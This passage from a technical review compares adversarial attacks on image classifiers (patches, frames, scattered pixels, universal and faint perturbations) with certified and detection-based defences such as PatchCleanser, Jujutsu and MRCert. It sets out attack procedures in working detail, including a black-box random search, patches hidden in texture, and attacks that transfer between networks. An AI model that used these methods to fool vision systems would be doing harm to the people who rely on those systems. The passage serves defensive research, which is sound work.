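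The heat-based method also blacks out parts of unaltered photographs, since real objects register as hot too. This lowered VGG-19's accuracy on those photographs from 74.2% to 65.4%.

### Moving the suspicious region to other pictures

Two other defences paste the region into other pictures to distinguish a patch from a salient but harmless object. This tests whether the patch is enough to cause the same error elsewhere, whereas masking tests only whether the original error depends on the patch.

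*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) starts with a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer and keeps every point with at least 15% of the maximum heat. Because this region may include the real object as well as the patch, the method then classifies separate segments of the picture to find other plausible classes, draws maps for those classes, and subtracts them to get a second, narrower candidate region.

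SentiNet then pastes the region into 100 clean pictures and counts how many get the suspicious label. A large region could cause errors just by hiding what is underneath, so the test is repeated with random noise in the same shape. A patch should change the label of many pictures, while the noise should leave the network confident. SentiNet flags a picture if the number of changed labels and the network's confidence with noise lie far enough outside the range seen with clean pictures, so it needs no examples of attacks.

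When a toaster patch covered about 25% of the picture, SentiNet detected 98.5% of the successful attacks on VGG-16 and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it detected the patch in 93.7% of frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the frames without one. SentiNet detects attacks but does not recover the right label.

Jujutsu, a defence by Chen and colleagues, uses a smoothed gradient map to find the suspected patch. It pastes the patch into two other photographs, over the area of each that matters least to the classifier's prediction, so that the patch is less likely to hide the main object. If both photographs then get the same label as the suspicious picture, Jujutsu masks the patch in that picture, fills in the area with a generative network and runs the classifier again. If the label doesn't change, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false.

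For patches covering 5% to 7% of ImageNet pictures, this procedure detected 96.9% of attacks on ResNet-50 and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean pictures. It recovered the right label in 77.5% of attacks, compared with 75.2% for masking alone. On photographs of celebrities, where the network has to recognise a particular face, the recovery rates were 64.6% and 48.1%.

Removing the attacker's target label is much easier than recovering the right one. Masking three quarters of the suspicious pixels removed the target label in over 99.9% of attacks. One reason is that Jujutsu's box covers about 20% of the picture, three to four times the area of the patch, so masking it also hides part of the photograph. In a test with a printed patch beside a phone, masking half of the box recovered the right label in 95% of the attacked frames, compared with 82% when masking all of it.

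### When heat doesn't lead to the patch

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that SentiNet depends on finding the right region. When Chen and colleagues tested it on their smaller patches, it detected only 73% of attacks. They explain that a patch can be highlighted in the maps for several classes, so subtracting those maps removes it. This is plausible, given the long feature vectors that patches produce. But Chen and colleagues tested SentiNet as a competitor to their own method, and on a different network.

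Both groups also found that patches designed to draw less heat were much less effective, which suggests that heat and effectiveness are closely linked for universal, targeted patches. But the "bus" patch of Subramanya and colleagues usually succeeded without drawing any heat.

Untargeted attacks are harder for Jujutsu. Chen and colleagues tried masking and filling in without the pasting step, but had very limited success. Pasting may not help much with such attacks, because a patch that only changes the label from one breed of dog to another may not produce the new label in a picture without a dog.

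### Finding the patch by its statistics

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) looks for unusual tokens in a vision transformer instead of hot regions. It turns each token's vector into a probability distribution with softmax, then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the average for clean pictures at the same position. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The defence then applies a random mix of transformations to the most unusual tokens, usually two to eight of the 196, to destroy the information they carry.

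With a 40-by-40-pixel toaster patch, ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet was 3.6% without the defence and 78.8% with it. The defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 80.5% to 80.1%. If these figures hold, the patch's effect depends on a few tokens. However, the paper contains errors. One table gives an accuracy of 100.3%, and several results for attacks with multiple patches are identical to those for a different attack with a single patch.

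Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to tell patched pictures from clean ones, using features from VGG16 or a vision transformer. On ImageNet pictures with a patch seen in training, the best detector was right 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the nine others, the best average accuracy was 76.9%. All ten were ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues, so a patch made in another way might be even harder to recognise. Jujutsu tests how a region affects the classifier's prediction instead of how it looks, and it detected 99.5% of attacks with five target classes on ImageNet without training on patches.

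### Masks that don't depend on finding the patch

The results so far come from particular attacks, so a different patch might do better. Some defences instead come with a proof that, for certain photographs, no patch of a given size can change the classifier's answer.

PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses a network with small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only a small window of the last feature grid. Its robust masking step removes the window with the most evidence for a class before adding up the scores. This resembles searching a heatmap, except that a high score at one position can only come from nearby pixels. The defence removes very high scores produced by the patch, and modest ones may be too weak to change the answer. If the true class is far enough ahead in the rest of the grid, this is enough to prove that the patch cannot change the answer.

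*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks the picture itself, so it works with any classifier. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of a 224-by-224 picture, the paper's formula gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, placed at most 33 pixels apart.

PatchCleanser first runs the classifier on the picture under each of 36 masks in turn. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that prediction. Otherwise, it takes each mask that led to a minority prediction and adds a second mask, trying every mask in the set in turn. If the prediction stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority prediction.

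Suppose a photograph of a banana contains a toaster patch. Under 33 masks, the patch stays effective and the network outputs "toaster". One mask hides the whole patch and the output is "banana", while two others hide part of it and the output is "notebook". Adding a second mask to the one that hides the whole patch never changes the output, so "banana" passes. "Notebook" fails because one of the second masks hides the rest of the patch, which changes the output to "banana".

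The guarantee applies to photographs that the network would classify correctly, without a patch, under any one or two of the masks. There are 666 such combinations. For such a photograph:

- The first 36 answers can't all be wrong, because at least one mask hides the whole patch.
- A wrong minority answer always fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right label.
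- If the right label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch always passes the second round.

PatchCleanser therefore returns the right label whatever the patch looks like. The share of test photographs that meet the condition is the certified accuracy. The table gives the results on ImageNet for a square patch anywhere in the picture:

| Defence | Accuracy, no patch | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
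|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16 | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The figures for accuracy without a patch are for defences set up against a 2% patch. Undefended, the ResNet reaches 82.3% and the transformer 84.8%, so PatchCleanser lowers accuracy without a patch by less than one percentage point. But it is slow, because it runs the classifier at least 36 times per picture.

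Whether a photograph meets the condition depends only on how well the network classifies it with areas blanked out, not on how easily patches fool the network. This may be why the transformer gets the better guarantee, since transformers handle ordinary image damage well even though an adversarial square fools them easily. But this transformer was also more accurate than the ResNet to begin with.

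The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. Assuming a larger patch requires larger masks, which lowers the certified accuracy. With the transformer, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a 64-by-64-pixel patch, or 8% of the picture, and 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of it. The original toaster patch must cover about 10% of the picture to succeed 90% of the time, so PatchCleanser could guarantee correct classification for fewer than half of the photographs against it.

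These percentages also can't be compared directly with results against particular attacks. *STRAP-ViT* lists its own 78.8% beside PatchCleanser's 62.1%, but 78.8% is the accuracy against one kind of patch, while 62.1% is a lower limit on accuracy against any patch of the assumed size.

### Certificates for pictures that already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, because checking the condition requires a clean photograph and its true label. Someone who receives a new picture doesn't know whether it contains a patch. They could check whether every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked picture, but a picture with a successful patch normally fails this check, because covering the patch changes the answer back.

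*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using up to four masks. If a picture fails the first check, MRCert looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same wherever three more are placed. If it finds one, it can prove that its answer would be the same for any picture that differs from this one by a single patch of the assumed size. The original photograph is one of those pictures, so the patch can't have changed the defence's answer. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, since the network may misclassify the original photograph too.

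Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16-pixel patches. Of the attacked images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1%. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, it did so for 24.8%. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

MRCert is less accurate than PatchCURE when a patch is present. With the larger patches, it labelled 49.0% of the attacked photographs correctly, with or without a certificate, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE. On clean photographs, both were about 81% accurate.

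### Several patches, other shapes and frames

These guarantees mostly assume one square patch, but PatchCleanser's proof works for any set of shapes, as long as at least one mask covers each of them. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, including strips as wide as the picture. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1% squares alone. The certified accuracy was 45.8% for two separate 1% squares and 63.2% for a single 2% square.

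None of these tests covers an adversarial frame. The only rectangle that contains a whole frame is the picture itself, and masking that would leave nothing to classify. The rectangle guarantee can cover any one side of a one-pixel frame, but not all four at once. Treating the frame as four patches would require the network to classify the picture correctly under every combination of eight masks. PatchGuard has a similar difficulty, because a frame affects positions all around the edge of the grid, which don't fit into one small window.

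However, a frame is easy to mask if the defender expects one, because its position is known. Żołna and colleagues in effect tested this when they used a black border as a control, since blacking out a trained frame of the same width gives the same picture. At a width of four pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.10% with the trained frame and 72.34% with the black one, so masking the frame would undo nearly all of the damage. Cutting it off would restore the original photograph and bring accuracy back to 76.13%.

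By the same reasoning, adding one border-shaped mask to PatchCleanser's set would extend its guarantee to frames up to the width of that mask. The network would then also have to classify the image correctly when the border mask is combined with each of the others. There seems to be no published measurement of how much this would lower certified accuracy. The drop might be small, since the black border did so little harm, but a mask over the edge also hides a strip of the photograph, which the added border did not.

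## Attack success compared with invisible full-image changes

A trained frame four pixels wide makes ResNet-50 misclassify almost every photograph, and an invisible full-image perturbation can do the same. Equal success rates don't make the two attacks equally strong, because the frame attack may change a few pixels by any amount, while the full-image attack may change every pixel but only very slightly.

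### Measuring the size of a change

Which change is larger depends on the measure. The L1 size adds up the absolute changes to all colour values. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives large changes more weight. The table gives both for a 224-by-224 picture with values from 0 to 1. It assumes that patches, frames and scattered pixels change each of their values by 0.5:

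| Change | Values changed | Largest change | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
| Frame 2 pixels wide | 5,328 | 0.5 | 36.5 | 2,664 |
| Patch covering 2% | 3,011 | 0.5 | 27.4 | 1,505 |
| Patch of 20 by 20 pixels | 1,200 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 600 |
| 50 scattered pixels | 150 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 75 |

By L2, the 2% patch is more than twice as large as the full-image change. By L1, it is about a third as large.

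If a score is linear with evenly spread weights, the effect of a change depends only on its L1 size. With an average weight of 0.001, the full-image change raises the score by 4.7 and the patch raises it by 1.5. A patch that fools a network just as often must therefore raise the score more per unit of change than this linear model predicts. One way it can do this is by producing extreme feature values in convolutional networks.

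In real attacks, too, the gap depends on how the change is measured. When Alrasheedi and Zhong attacked VGG16, their visible patch changed the average colour value by 4.5 steps out of 255, and a full-image perturbation changed it by 3.4. But the mean squared change was 595 for the patch, about 31 times the perturbation's 19.

These numbers don't measure visibility. The 50 scattered pixels are the smallest change in the table by both L1 and L2, but they can be bright dots that are easy to notice.

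### With access to the network

The next table compares white-box attacks on networks without a defence:

| Attack | Full-image perturbation | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific, any error | 99.5–100% | 82–98% (0.8% of the picture) | 100% (2 pixels wide) |
| Image-specific, chosen class | every image tried | 95–99% (3.2%) | 100% (3 pixels) |
| Universal, any error | 78–94% | 79% (2%) | at least 86% (1 pixel) |
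| Universal, chosen class | no comparable figure | 95–99.6% (5%) | 99.4–99.8% (6 pixels) |

The figures for image-specific patches and frames, and for universal ones with a chosen class, come from *Sparse-RS*, which used VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The full-image figures come from Alrasheedi and Zhong, Szegedy and colleagues' AlexNet experiments, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The remaining two figures come from Karmon and colleagues (patches) and Żołna and colleagues (frames). Karmon and colleagues aimed their patches at a chosen class, so patches trained to cause any error might do better than 79%.

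With full access to the network, most of these attacks succeed nearly every time, so the smallest change that works is a better measure of an attack's strength than its success rate. In Alrasheedi and Zhong's full-image attack on ResNet-50, each step changed every colour value by 3 out of 255. The average total change was 2.9, so one step must usually have been enough. Newer networks are no safer without a defence, as Pulfer and colleagues showed by testing DINOv2.

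Invisible perturbations lose some of this advantage when one pattern has to work on many photographs. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, define such a pattern ρ for a classifier C by two conditions:

Pr(C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x)) ≥ δ, with the size of ρ at most ξ

The first condition sets the fooling ratio δ, the share of photographs x whose label the pattern must change. Akhtar and colleagues required at least 0.8. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they limited the pattern to either a maximum change of 10 in any value or an L2 size of 2,000, each about 4% of the images' average on the same measure. The 2% patch in the first table has an L2 size of about 7,000, roughly 3.5 times the limit.

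Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the pattern by going through a set of training photographs one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and brings the result back within the size limit. The algorithm usually needs several passes through the set. A network has many such patterns, and going through the photographs in a different order produces a different but similar-looking one.

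The method needs only 2,000 training photographs, two per ImageNet class, to reach a fooling ratio of about 50%, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

A fooling ratio differs slightly from a success rate because it counts every changed label, even if the original label was wrong. Most of the patch and frame figures count only photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack.

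The success of invisible changes also depends on the attacker's goal. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four models that describe pictures in words. Changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, made the description wrong for 93% to 99.8% of pictures, but made it match a different, randomly chosen picture only 2% to 41% of the time.

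These low targeted success rates may come from a weak search. Zini and colleagues optimised only the output of the image encoder, for 50 steps. Allowing changes four times as large raised success on one model from 9% to 25%, but hardly helped on the other three. The models also aren't classifiers, so the results don't fill the gap in the table.

### With only the network's scores

*Sparse-RS* gives the closest comparison among visible attacks, because it uses one black-box search method to attack the same two networks with scattered pixels, patches and frames. The attacker sees the score of every class but not the weights or gradients.

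The search starts with random colours. At each step, it tries a random change, runs the network, and keeps the change only if it lowers the true class's score relative to the highest other score or, in a targeted attack, raises the target class's probability. The changes are large at first and become smaller.

For scattered pixels, a proposal swaps some of the chosen pixels for others and gives the new ones random colours. For an untargeted patch, four proposals in a row recolour a square inside it and the fifth moves the whole patch. A frame can't move, so the search only recolours parts of it. The results were:

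| Attack | Goal | Share of pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Median queries, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered pixels | any error | 0.1% | 97.6% | 94.6% | 150 |
| 20-by-20 patch | any error | 0.8% | 87.8% | 79.5% | 438 |
| 2-pixel frame | any error | 3.5% | 90.2% | 94.0% | 588 |
| 150 scattered pixels | chosen class | 0.3% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 6,960 |
| 40-by-40 patch | chosen class | 3.2% | 72.7% | 55.6% | 34,775 |
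| 3-pixel frame | chosen class | 5.3% | 65.7% | 88.0% | 15,325 |

The untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per photograph. In the targeted tests, the limit was 100,000 queries for scattered pixels and 50,000 for the other two attacks. The higher limit explains little of the scattered pixels' lead, since they had already reached about 90% success on VGG-16 and 80% on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries.

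Scattered pixels therefore do better than a patch with eight times as many pixels, or a frame with 35 times as many. This is probably because an attacker who can change pixels anywhere can pick the ones that the network responds to most, while a patch also has to include their neighbours. So a patch is an inefficient way to use a small number of pixels, at least on convolutional networks in digital images. On the transformer that Fu and colleagues tested, scattered pixels were also slightly more effective than replacing one whole square.

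The search doesn't have to find the very best pixels. For a linear score with d on-off inputs, *Sparse-RS* proves an upper bound on the average number of queries needed to find k inputs that all belong to the m most useful ones:

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With d = 150,528, k = 150 and m = 15,000, this comes to fewer than 10,700 queries. Measuring the effect of each input separately would take about 150,000. Real networks aren't linear, but the result makes it plausible that a blind search can succeed so quickly.

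For scattered pixels, this random search beat attacks that use gradients. It produced the chosen class on 98% of photographs for VGG-16 and 96% for ResNet-50, compared with 63% and 68% for the best gradient attack on whole pixels. A gradient shows how to adjust a pixel's colour, but it is a poor guide to which combination of pixels to change. Gradient attacks still did better for patches and frames, where the attacker has little or no choice of pixels.

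Whether a patch or a frame works better seems to depend on the network. In targeted attacks, the patch did better on VGG-16 and the frame did much better on ResNet-50. Universal attacks showed the same pattern. On VGG-16, a 50-by-50 patch produced the chosen class 71% of the time, compared with 56% for a six-pixel frame. On ResNet-50, the patch succeeded 30% of the time and the frame 65%. This may be because ResNet-50 gives every position of its last grid equal weight, including the edge. VGG-16 learns separate weights for each position, and may rely less on the edge because objects are rarely there.

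Each universal attack took 100,000 rounds with 30 photographs, or three million runs of the network. Success depended heavily on the target. A patch for "digital clock" succeeded over 90% of the time on both networks, but one for "colobus", a monkey, succeeded 80% of the time on VGG-16 and never on ResNet-50. A target's difficulty therefore depends partly on the network, whereas Karmon and colleagues' guess about baseballs and volcanoes would suggest that it depends only on what the real object looks like.

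Kazoom and colleagues also describe their attack as black-box, and their targeted rates are much higher. But they don't explain how they train on the attacked network's output without its gradients, so their figures belong with the white-box results.

### Attacks made on another network

Universal full-image perturbations computed on one convolutional network often fool others when the attacker accepts any wrong label. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 did so. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes a pattern computed only on GoogLeNet that worked better on ResNet-50 than on GoogLeNet itself. Its mean squared change was below 50, or typically about seven steps out of 255 per pixel value. Universal perturbations transfer less reliably to transformers, according to *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded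 Transformer* (2026).

The targeted patches and frames in *Sparse-RS* hardly transferred between networks. Universal patches made with gradients on ResNet-50 produced the chosen class on VGG-16 in 3.3% of cases, and patches made on VGG-16 never did so on ResNet-50. For frames, both rates were zero. Adding momentum to the search, which helps image-specific full-image perturbations transfer, lowered the 3.3% rate to 1.3%.

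Much of this contrast comes from the different goals. The ready-made patches that Kumar and Agarwal tested seldom produced their target class on VGG-16 or ResNet-50, but they reduced the number of correct answers by about 41% on VGG-16 and 26% on ResNet-50. So patches also transfer fairly well if any error counts, though probably less well than full-image perturbations. The frames may also have caused errors on the second network, but *Sparse-RS* reports only how often they produced the target class.

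### Printing

Visible attacks have a clear advantage in the physical world. Printed patches, glasses and stickers have all fooled networks, whereas a full-image perturbation would have to cover everything the camera sees and still work despite the camera's errors.

Shao's patch mostly withstood random colour errors of up to 20%, which is about six times the whole budget of an 8/255 perturbation. Errors that large could make it hard for such a perturbation to survive printing, but wouldn't necessarily destroy it, because random errors partly cancel out. Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding that JPEG compression sometimes undoes faint perturbations, but not often enough to serve as a defence. They also cite evidence that perturbed objects in real scenes can still fool networks.

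Frames seem harder to use in the physical world than patches. To work as designed, a printed frame would have to line up with the edge of the camera's picture, which is difficult without access to the camera. Żołna and colleagues, *Sparse-RS*, and Alrasheedi and Zhong all tested their frames digitally.

### Networks trained against faint changes

Adversarial training is the standard defense against full-image perturbations. At each step, an algorithm alters the training photographs within a small limit to cause errors, and the network learns to classify the altered photographs correctly.

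Adversarial training seems to give little protection against patches. In tests by Kimhi and colleagues, a randomly placed patch from Pintor and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 36% of photographs and a normally trained one on 39%. The patch was made against other networks, so one made against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 might fool it more often.

A linear example shows why resistance to one change needn't carry over to the other. Suppose the true class leads by 5, and no change of up to 8/255 can reduce that lead by more than 4. The absolute weights on all the colour values then add up to at most 4 / 0.0314, or about 127.5. A patch that changes its values by 0.5 can reduce the lead by half the total weight under it:

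| Share of the weight under the patch | Reduction of the lead |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 31.9 |

A patch covering 2% of the picture is harmless if the classifier spreads its weight evenly across the picture, but it changes the answer if a tenth of the weight lies under it. Training against small changes limits the total weight but not how concentrated it is, and an attacker can put the patch where the weight is greatest.

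*Sparse-RS* tested scattered-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained against perturbations of limited L2 or L1 size. Changing 24 pixels, 2.3% of an image, raised the error rate to 86% for the L2-trained network and 81% for the L1-trained one. Changing only 24 single colour values instead of whole pixels gave rates of 63% and 38%. These smaller changes are close in L1 size to those used to train the L1 network, which is consistent with its lower error rate. Adversarial training therefore seems to help most when an attack is small by the same measure as the training perturbations.

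### Faint changes to part of a picture

Patches are localised and strong, while full-image perturbations are neither, so comparing them can't show which property matters more. Alrasheedi and Zhong separated the two properties by making faint changes near the edge of a picture. Their attack starts with a border one pixel wide and takes up to 15 gradient steps. If it fails, it widens the border by a pixel, reduces the step size and starts again.

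The table compares it with their other attacks. All were image-specific and could cause any error. The rates are averages over six convolutional networks and two versions of a vision transformer:

| Attack | Share of the picture changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, 50 by 50 pixels | 5% | 85% |
| Visible frame, 5 pixels wide | 9% | 96% |
| Faint border, 5 pixels wide | 9% | 56% |
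| Faint border, 10 pixels wide | 17% | 82% |
| Faint border, 20 pixels wide | 32.5% | 95% |
| Faint border, 40 pixels wide | 59% | 99% |
| Faint change to the whole picture | 100% | 99.9% |

At a width of five pixels, the visible frame succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the faint border. The faint border needed nearly four times the area to match that success rate, so strength and area can partly substitute for each other. The exact gap is uncertain because the visible attacks could take 50 steps and the faint one only 15 at each width.

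Alrasheedi and Zhong judged visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the mean squared change is smaller. This ratio is a poor guide here because the untouched centre lowers the average, so a narrow border can contain strong changes and still score well. Some of the published values also look wrong. The paper reports a ratio of 38.9 decibels for the visible patch on VGG16, but the patch's mean squared change of 595 corresponds to about 20 decibels.

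They also drew Grad-CAM maps for three photographs. When the faint border was too narrow to cause an error, the heat stayed on the object. When the attack succeeded, the heat moved, sometimes to places outside both the border and the object. In two of the photographs, the visible patch and frame became the hottest regions. In the third, a faint one-pixel border was enough to cause an error, and the visible patch and frame also caused errors but did not become the hottest regions. Three examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a visible attack dominates the map mainly when the photograph is hard to fool. A photograph that is easy to fool needs only a small change, so most of the evidence for the wrong class can come from the photograph itself.

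Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined faint noise to the centre of 50 photographs. Projected gradient descent, with the noise capped at 0.02, fooled Inception-v3 every time when it could change all or three quarters of the picture. It succeeded 84% of the time with half the picture and 36% with a quarter. With a quarter, it also needed about 24 times as many steps as with the whole picture.

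These figures may even understate how much confining the noise weakens the attack. With steps of 0.01 and a cap of 0.02, the range of the noise can at most double after the first step. Reddy and Gujral report that the range was almost four times as large when the noise covered a quarter of the picture as when it covered the whole, so the cap may not have worked as described.

### Patches that people don't notice

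The attack in *IAP* hides a strong patch instead of limiting every change to a small amount. It chooses a textured area, where people notice changes less, that the classifier also relies on to recognise the true class. The patch starts as a copy of the pixels already there. At each step, the attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values together to preserve its basic colour, and it penalises changes in smooth areas.

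The tests used a separate patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with "toaster" as the target. Each patch covered 14% of the picture. For comparison, the paper also tested a patch of the same size whose changes could not exceed 16/255:

| Patch | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-Tiny | Swin-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Brown and colleagues | 100% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Method of Karmon and colleagues | 93.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
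| Changes capped at 16/255 | 96.5% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 70.5% |
| IAP | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

A patch evidently doesn't have to be conspicuous to produce a chosen class if it is large enough. On Swin-Base, IAP's success rate fell from 99.4% to 72.2% when the patch covered only 2% of the picture, and the smaller patches were also easier to see. Success drops much more steeply for very small areas, where Gu and colleagues' single squares rarely caused errors when each pixel value could change by only 8/255.

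In a visibility test, 28 people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of original and altered photographs. They picked out the altered one 4.2% of the time for IAP, which hides its changes in texture, and 94.5% of the time for the patch with capped changes. Limiting the change to each colour value therefore doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible, at least when people can compare it with the original and it has a sharp edge.

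The IAP paper also takes its Grad-CAM results as evidence against the salience account, the claim that networks "look at" a patch. The hottest point of the map lay outside the patch in about 70% of cases on average, and in 54% on ResNet-50. But a random point would lie outside a patch of this size 86% of the time, so the hottest point fell inside the patch about twice as often as chance predicts, and more than three times as often on ResNet-50. This doesn't show that the patch attracted the heat, because the attack chooses places that were already hot for the true class.

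Defences that search for conspicuous regions did badly against IAP patches. Jujutsu stopped every patch made with Brown and colleagues' method, but 99.8% of the IAP patches still made the classifier output "toaster". Across six defences, IAP's success rate ranged from 79% to 100%.

A black-box version starts on ResNet-50 and uses up to 12,000 queries to adapt the patch to the network under attack. It caused an error on 89% to 97% of photographs, depending on the network. Printed patches caused errors in 70% of cases, in a test of only five kinds of object with five pictures each. Those patches also started from a picture of a sticker, so the result doesn't show that a patch hidden in the texture of one photograph would still work when printed.

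### Patches combined with noise

Kumar and Agarwal combined visible patches with random noise over the whole image. Besides the Gaussian noise described earlier, they tried impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to extreme values, much like a scattered-pixel attack that doesn't optimise which pixels to change.

With impulse noise, ResNet-50's accuracy on patched pictures fell from 61% to 12%, and the patch's target class rose from 7% to 30% of predictions. About half of the additional errors therefore went to the target class. ViT-B/16 lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, but the target class gained only 5, so most of the additional errors must have come from the noise itself or from its effect on the rest of the picture.
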